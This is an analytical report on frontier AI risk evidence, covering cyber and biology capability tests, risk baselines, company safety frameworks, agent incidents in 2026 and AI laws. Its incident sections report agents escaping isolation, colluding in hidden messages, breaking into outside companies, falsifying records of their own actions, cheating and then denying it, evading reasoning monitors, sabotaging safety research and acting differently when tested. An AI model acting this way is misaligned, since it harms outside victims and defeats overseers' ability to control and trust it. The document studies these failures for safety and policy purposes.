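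*Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof of danger. The praise seems fair, because a less restrictive precaution needs less evidence to justify it. OpenAI kept its product and blocked some uses of it, whereas Pfizer lost its European market for a feed additive.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and tests that can only rule out

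In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a model designed for writing software, became the first that OpenAI classified as High for cybersecurity. In this category, High means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI had reviewed past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them required three skills: finding useful weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose one test for each skill. A model that failed any of the tests could not be rated High, and every earlier model had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. On the most realistic test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated operations, while its predecessor completed 8.

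Passing did not prove that the model was High, because the tests were easier than real conditions. The simulated networks had no defenders to notice and respond to an attack, and one test covered only web applications. OpenAI therefore called good results on all three "necessary but not sufficient". This is a reasonable way to design an inexpensive test for a rare danger, as long as everyone remembers that it can only rule the danger out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful when he described the model as the first that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026), since his company had said only that it could not rule this out.

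OpenAI added automated monitoring, limited some advanced abilities to trusted users, and set up ways to act against accounts that misused the model. It later applied the same approach to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with these cyber safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability, within seven months. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

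In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Without waiting for more evidence, it put Astra under tighter security, monitored all work in which the model acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

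Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but this was weak evidence because the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model. Experts also set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

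That last result comes close to directly demonstrating the ability in OpenAI's definition. Developers can get such evidence about cyber capabilities because software behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, and a test attack need not hurt anyone. No equivalent test exists for biological weapons, because asking volunteers to make one would be unethical. The biological classifications may therefore remain precautionary for much longer than the cyber one did.

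OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. The company warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate users, including people defending their own systems.

OpenAI also published figures on how well the safeguards worked. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the previous model. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers and restrictions on suspicious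 accounts, so the true figure could be much lower.

Another safeguard had become weaker. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it did not say how much risk remained or what level would have been unacceptable.

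### What a trial of 153 novices can exclude

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology comes from a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). To test whether high scores on written tests translate into practical skill, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. The tasks were a safe stand-in for techniques with both peaceful and harmful uses. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results.

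Of the people with AI, 5.2% (about 4 of 77) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about 5 of 76) of those with only the internet. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal.

A standard calculation gives a rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates:

ratio = 5.2 / 6.6 ≈ 0.8, with an interval of about 0.2 to 2.8

The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not triple a novice's chance of finishing, but poor evidence against a doubling. If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result.

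The researchers later combined results from the separate tasks, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or a slight handicap. This also suggests that the lack of a significant difference on the core tasks does not mean AI had no effect.

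The trial is relevant to the decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent because both date from mid-2025. It suggests that models of that generation helped beginners much less in a laboratory than the 2.53-times uplift on written plans might imply. In hindsight, the precautions may have been early, but they were still reasonable. The trial's results were not available when the companies decided, and they would not have ruled out a doubling anyway.

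The trial is less informative about determined attackers. OpenAI's experts worried most about a persistent, resourceful novice, who might have more time, money and motivation than a trial volunteer. A team with some training might benefit either more or less than a beginner.

Its results will also age quickly. ChatGPT agent scored below High in OpenAI's cyber tests in July 2025, and Astra reached Critical 14 months later. Models' laboratory skills may improve much more slowly, but nobody can assume that they haven't improved. Anthropic has run a further uplift trial in virology for its next threshold, ASL-4. No published laboratory trial of novices appears to have tested a 2026 model yet.

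### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Both trials measured marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds to what already exists without it:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without the model

The idea is sensible because a model that repeats what is in any library adds almost nothing, however alarming the text looks. So Anthropic did not design its ASL-3 measures to block single, commonly available facts. But developers have to decide what the world "without the model" contains, and that decision can completely change their estimate of what the model adds.

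Anthropic's safeguards report measures harm relative to a world where attackers have only the kinds of tools available in 2023. A developer could instead compare its new model with the best model already available. Suppose the chance of some attack was 1% a year with 2023 tools, and each of ten successive models raises it by a tenth. Each developer would add only a tenth to the existing risk, which looks minor, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6% a year.

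Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as 2023, can exaggerate what restricting it achieves. The restriction prevents little harm if anyone can download a rival's model that gives the same dangerous help. A company choosing between safeguards needs to know what they would prevent today, so a current baseline suits that decision better. A fixed baseline is still needed to judge whether the total risk has become too high.

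Developers also compare new models with their own earlier ones. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already in general use. The comparison is useful evidence if the assessment of the older model was sound, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to the new one.

### How outsiders rate the company policies

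Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall without new science.

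Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, whereas HSE set numerical limits for industrial plants. Most of the companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Many kept wide discretion over important decisions, for example by saying they "may consider" pausing development.

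These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. They do not show how good the safeguards are, and a company can do more or less than it promises. The criteria also come from a framework that SaferAI helped to develop, and another organisation might weight them differently. The finding about tolerable risk is the most convincing because it matches the developers' own documents, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both explained their decisions in detail without stating what level of risk would have been too high.

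A developer could reply that a numerical limit is pointless when nobody can estimate the risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give this reply some support in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They point out that fault trees and event trees work when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI model is used in too many settings for anyone to make such a list. They also found no agreement on the best method for modelling AI risks, although some new laws and codes expect companies to model them.

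HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran, not on reactor accident rates. An AI company could likewise state a limit on the added risk it would impose on the public, even if it could estimate the actual risk only within a broad range. Outsiders could then dispute both the limit and the estimate. Without a stated limit, they cannot tell whether a company has kept to its standard or changed it.

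*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI developers and users do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system, although such a list is the first step of an ordinary hazard analysis.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and weakened that commitment. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

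The new policy also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgment of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of a later Anthropic system card. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks from all its models.

A serious argument supports the change. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, a pause by one company removes little risk and may leave the most capable models to less careful developers. This is again an argument from marginal risk, with the competitor's next model as the baseline.

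Every company can reason the same way, so each may be willing to stop if the others do, but none will stop first. Companies can still choose to pause, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's development in August. But a developer that promises to pause only when it has a comfortable lead is least bound by that promise when the race is close, which is also when it has the most reason to hurry its safety work.

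## AI agents acting outside their instructions: what has been observed and counted

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025 mainly protected against people misusing a model. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers without being asked to. (An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools, such as a web browser.) Over the next few weeks Anthropic and a British government institute found that agents in their own tests had also attacked real organisations.

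### How training could lead to overreach

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is only a rough measure of what the developers want. If copying a hidden answer scores as well as solving the problem, training makes copying more likely too.

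Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of a program from about ten years ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race in a boat-racing game. An agent that can find security flaws has many more ways to cheat, some of which involve computers it has no permission to use. The worry is loss of control, in which still more capable agents act against their operators' wishes on a large scale and nobody can stop them.

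| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a measured score | Developers train models this way |
| The model learns ways to score that nobody intended | Researchers have seen this in many systems |
| A capable agent exceeds its authority in order to score | Three organisations reported cases in summer 2026 |
| Agents cause a disaster and people cannot stop them | Nobody has seen this happen |

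OpenAI says that reward hacking in training may have contributed to the July break-in, and it has some evidence for this. During a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible, agents searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools more and more often, and training reinforced this behavior. Confirming the link would require training the same model without those rewards and checking whether it still broke into other systems.

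Loss of control would require agents to behave this way outside tests, hide it for a long time and keep running after people tried to shut them down. There is slight evidence of hiding. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program. No case so far shows agents surviving a determined attempt to stop them.

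### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack flawed software. It had switched off many of the safeguards in the models its customers use, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some agents got around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

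The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

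Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

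The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. One agent stopped because it doubted the attack was part of its task, then resumed after another posted a message telling it to go ahead.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted this among several missed warnings. Similarly, news of a stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977 never reached Three Mile Island.

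METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left it online.

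The three models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026. A newer internal model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but three incidents in three different tests are very little evidence of a trend.

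The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

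AISI partly blamed its own test. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they could use it for. A mistake in some of the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour.

### What the rates measure

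Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The real uncertainty is greater, because this interval assumes that the runs were independent and they were not. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to others.

The average also conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
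|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, it would probably have reported a rate two or three times as high. The other models' 44 clean runs show only that their average rate was probably below 7%, by the rule of three.

None of these rates was measured in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, set a difficult hacking task and left internet access open. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the systems around it, and found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If AISI's 8.2% fell 100-fold, it would be about 1 in 1,200. This is only an illustration, because the tests differ and most users never ask for anything like a hacking challenge. But a product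 that handles millions of tasks a day could produce many incidents even at a much lower rate.

Anthropic counted six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, a rate almost 2,000 times lower than AISI's. Much of this gap comes from what each organisation counted. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude broke into a real system, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Anthropic also divided by every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, including runs in which it may have had no reason to look beyond the test.

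AISI has measured cheating more generally, defining it as breaking an explicit rule or going outside the task's scope to reach the goal. Every model it tested cheated at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models often did not admit it.

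Whether GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions more often depended on the test. In September AISI reported on simulations in which an agent could carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software that the target gets from someone else. Astra completed such an attack without being asked to in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI used a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off. In OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports.

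Both results can be right, because Astra may have learned to respect a clearly marked target while still taking an indirect route when the limits are less obvious. A customer could not learn from either test alone how often Astra will misbehave in an office.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a failure rate is useful to a regulator only after an authority has fixed the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it applies to. They demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system, for which engineers can describe the relevant images fairly well. As Jackson and colleagues pointed out, nobody can do the same for the inputs to a general-purpose model.

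### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Even a realistic test covers far fewer requests than real use, in which popular AI models answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate what might go wrong at a larger scale.

An ordinary test records only whether each request produced a bad answer. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a bad answer, either by repeating the request many times or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible word. A request that produces a bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and one that does so once in a billion would both almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but the first is more worrying.

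The researchers then look at the most dangerous requests. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability of a bad answer that only one request in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of *n* requests. They found that it often follows a simple rule:

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate the constants *C* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of this table. The factor is then 9.2/13.8, or two thirds. The other rows are forecasts.

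| Number of requests (*n*) | −ln *Q*(*n*) | Chance of a bad answer from the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The developer has seen no bad answers, but can predict that someone making 100,000 varied requests will find one that produces a bad answer about once in 60 attempts. This resembles the precursor analysis used for nuclear plants.

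A rare failure also becomes likely over enough requests. If each of 100,000 requests had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts by asking Claude models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The tendency to forecast too high is useful because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

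They also tested whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The average error on these tests was only about 5 percentage points, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently with tools and a real task.

The main assumption is that future requests will resemble those in the test. People who want dangerous answers will change their requests when the old ones fail, and other users will find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many requests as in the original test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase.

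The risk from agents is also hard to estimate because they can influence one another. In July, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, so adding up their separate probabilities would have badly underestimated the chance of a large attack. The flooded generators at Fukushima were an example of the same common-cause problem.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A driver who sees a police car slows down, so a survey by police car would find very little speeding. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it does in real use. Suppose it recognises a share *s* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then

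measured rate = (1 − *s*) × rate when it does not recognise the test

If a model recognises 80% of tests and follows its instructions in all of those, a 5% rate of acting outside its instructions will look like 1%. Running more of the same tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

AISI tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* gives a sabotage rate of 7% for Mythos Preview when the model had to continue existing work. The researchers warned that the measured rates might be too low because Claude models had become good at recognising tests.

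Test awareness can also make the measured rate too high. A model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would refuse to do to a real company, as Mythos 5 may have done in Anthropic's test. The 29.2% from Astra's simulated attacks could likewise overstate what it would do to real people and computers, if its reasoning had identified those in the test as fictional. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, so a mistaken belief does not explain every case.

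Researchers can look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to consider the results together with its findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

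Records from real use would avoid much of this problem. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but nobody can calculate a rate from such a list without knowing how many tasks agents had performed in total.

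### The pauses in August and September

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet. It later paused some of its training and tightened security, as the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and moved staff to security and alignment work. It also began requiring automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever its more capable models used tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff must now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than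 a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Before releasing Astra in early September, OpenAI required models at the Critical capability threshold to have safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It also reported in its safety overview that Astra was much less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tests.

On 20 September another agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only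 once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

A few days later OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In October AISI published an update on making its tests more secure, and then an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted its supply-chain attack.

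The September escape came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so the August changes had not solved the problem. But contacting a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into dozens of servers, and a company that monitors its agents more closely will find more incidents.

### Precursors of catastrophe or ordinary security failures?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for serious dangers, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios. On this view the incidents were precursors, because agents got around controls, cooperated without permission and attacked people nobody had told them to attack. More capable agents could do the same with worse results.

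Anthropic described its own three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Someone had left an internet connection open, and Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and thought its public models' safeguards would have blocked the attacks. On this view, companies mainly need better isolation and monitoring, which security engineers already know how to provide.

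This second view explains well how the agents reached the outside world, but it explains less convincingly why they acted as they did there. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", a good name for fulfilling a request in a way the person making it never wanted. Isolation also failed at OpenAI, even though the company had tested it, because the agents found flaws nobody knew about.

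The incidents are reasonable evidence that capable agents will sometimes exceed their authority to complete a task, but much weaker evidence about loss of control. Precursor analysis at nuclear plants depends on known failure rates for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable rates for the people and programs that are supposed to stop an AI agent. There is also no agreed list of the further steps that would lead from a break-in to a catastrophe.

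Repeating the same tests on successive models, with the same isolation and safeguards, would help separate the two explanations. If agents exceed their authority more often as they become more capable, better isolation alone will not be enough. So far the results conflict. OpenAI's test shows a large improvement from Sol to Astra, while AISI's shows the opposite.

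## Frontier AI laws: what triggers a duty and what must be shown

Lawmakers began writing rules for frontier models before the incidents of 2026. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He then asked three experts to recommend a better approach.

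### Should rules wait for demonstrated harm?

In June 2025 the experts' working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which argued that good evidence includes "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis". The group pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. It wanted governments to use simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Medicine can insist on randomised trials because its methods are mature, but the science of testing AI is still immature.

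The nuclear comparison overstates how well forecasters can predict AI's effects. Physicists could calculate the effects of a bomb from well-tested theory, but no such theory predicts what a general-purpose model will do. The working group's comparison with tobacco is better, because cigarette companies knew much about the harm long before the public did, and AI developers also know far more about their models than regulators do. But this supports making companies disclose what they know more than restricting what they build.

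The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, it may leave people unprotected, especially if AI capabilities improve suddenly.

Opponents of early regulation want to wait until AI has demonstrably caused serious harm. They argue that early rules may target the wrong danger, write poor tests into law and burden small companies most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned against an approach "not calibrated for risk", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasters have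 neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe, so governments should not base costly restrictions on such estimates. They still supported measures that would be useful even if the risk were negligible.

Waiting for clear evidence of a harm makes sense when the harm starts small and a government can reverse it, but much less sense when the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe.

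The cost of the rule matters too. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause $10 billion of damage, has a chance *p* of happening each year, and would be prevented one time in ten by a new rule. The rule is worth having if

*p* × 0.1 × $10 billion > yearly cost of the rule

A rule that costs $5 million a year passes this test if *p* is above 0.5%, while an equally effective rule that costs $200 million a year passes only if *p* is above 20%. Disclosure rules are usually cheap and produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. Bommasani and colleagues recommended "evidence-generating policy" for this reason, and it is a good answer to the evidence dilemma.

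### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has rules for all general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for models that may pose "systemic risk". The stricter rules normally apply when training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train the model, exceeds 10^25. The Act then presumes that the model is capable enough to be dangerous. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may present evidence that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

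This presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under the *Pfizer* test EU authorities had to show an objective basis for believing there was a risk. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers developers one way to comply. A company that signs it divides each main risk into tiers, usually by what a model can do, and decides in advance which tiers it will accept and with what safeguards. For biological weapons, a low tier might cover models that help no more than a search engine does, and a higher tier might cover models that can guide a novice through most of the work. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. Before releasing a model, it sends the Commission's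 AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail.

The Code requires companies to state their limits more precisely than most had in their own policies, but they still choose the limits themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger.

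### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed SB 53, California's replacement for SB 1047, in September 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

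Under California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
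- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" has a numerical threshold. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also singled out accidents that kill 50 or more people, but it set a frequency above which it considered them intolerable.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

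Under SB 53, California does not approve models before release or set a limit on acceptable risk. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as "very light-touch". A company can write one framework for the state and keep another for its own decisions. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the state can enforce only the compliance framework.

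New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such prohibition. The frameworks and release reports it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

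The main difference is that New York has created an office inside its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers, and the office can write further rules. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must register with the department, help pay for the supervision, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
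|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million revenue for most duties | Same as California |
| What the developer must produce | Test results and a risk assessment | A framework, release reports and risk summaries | A framework, release reports and a registration |
| Who checks | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, Attorney General enforces | New supervisory office and Attorney General |
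| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million, but it could owe California only $1 million for each violation, or about 26 minutes' revenue.

Illinois' SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own framework. Neither California nor New York requires this outside check. But if the framework sets a poor limit, the audit will only confirm that the company complied with it.

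### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 500 billion × 15 trillion, or 4.5 × 10^25, operations. The EU's stricter rules would cover this model, but SB 53 would not.

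Compute is a rough guide to danger because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most small companies. Lawmakers considered it the most practical trigger available. EU chemical law uses tonnage as a trigger in much the same way.

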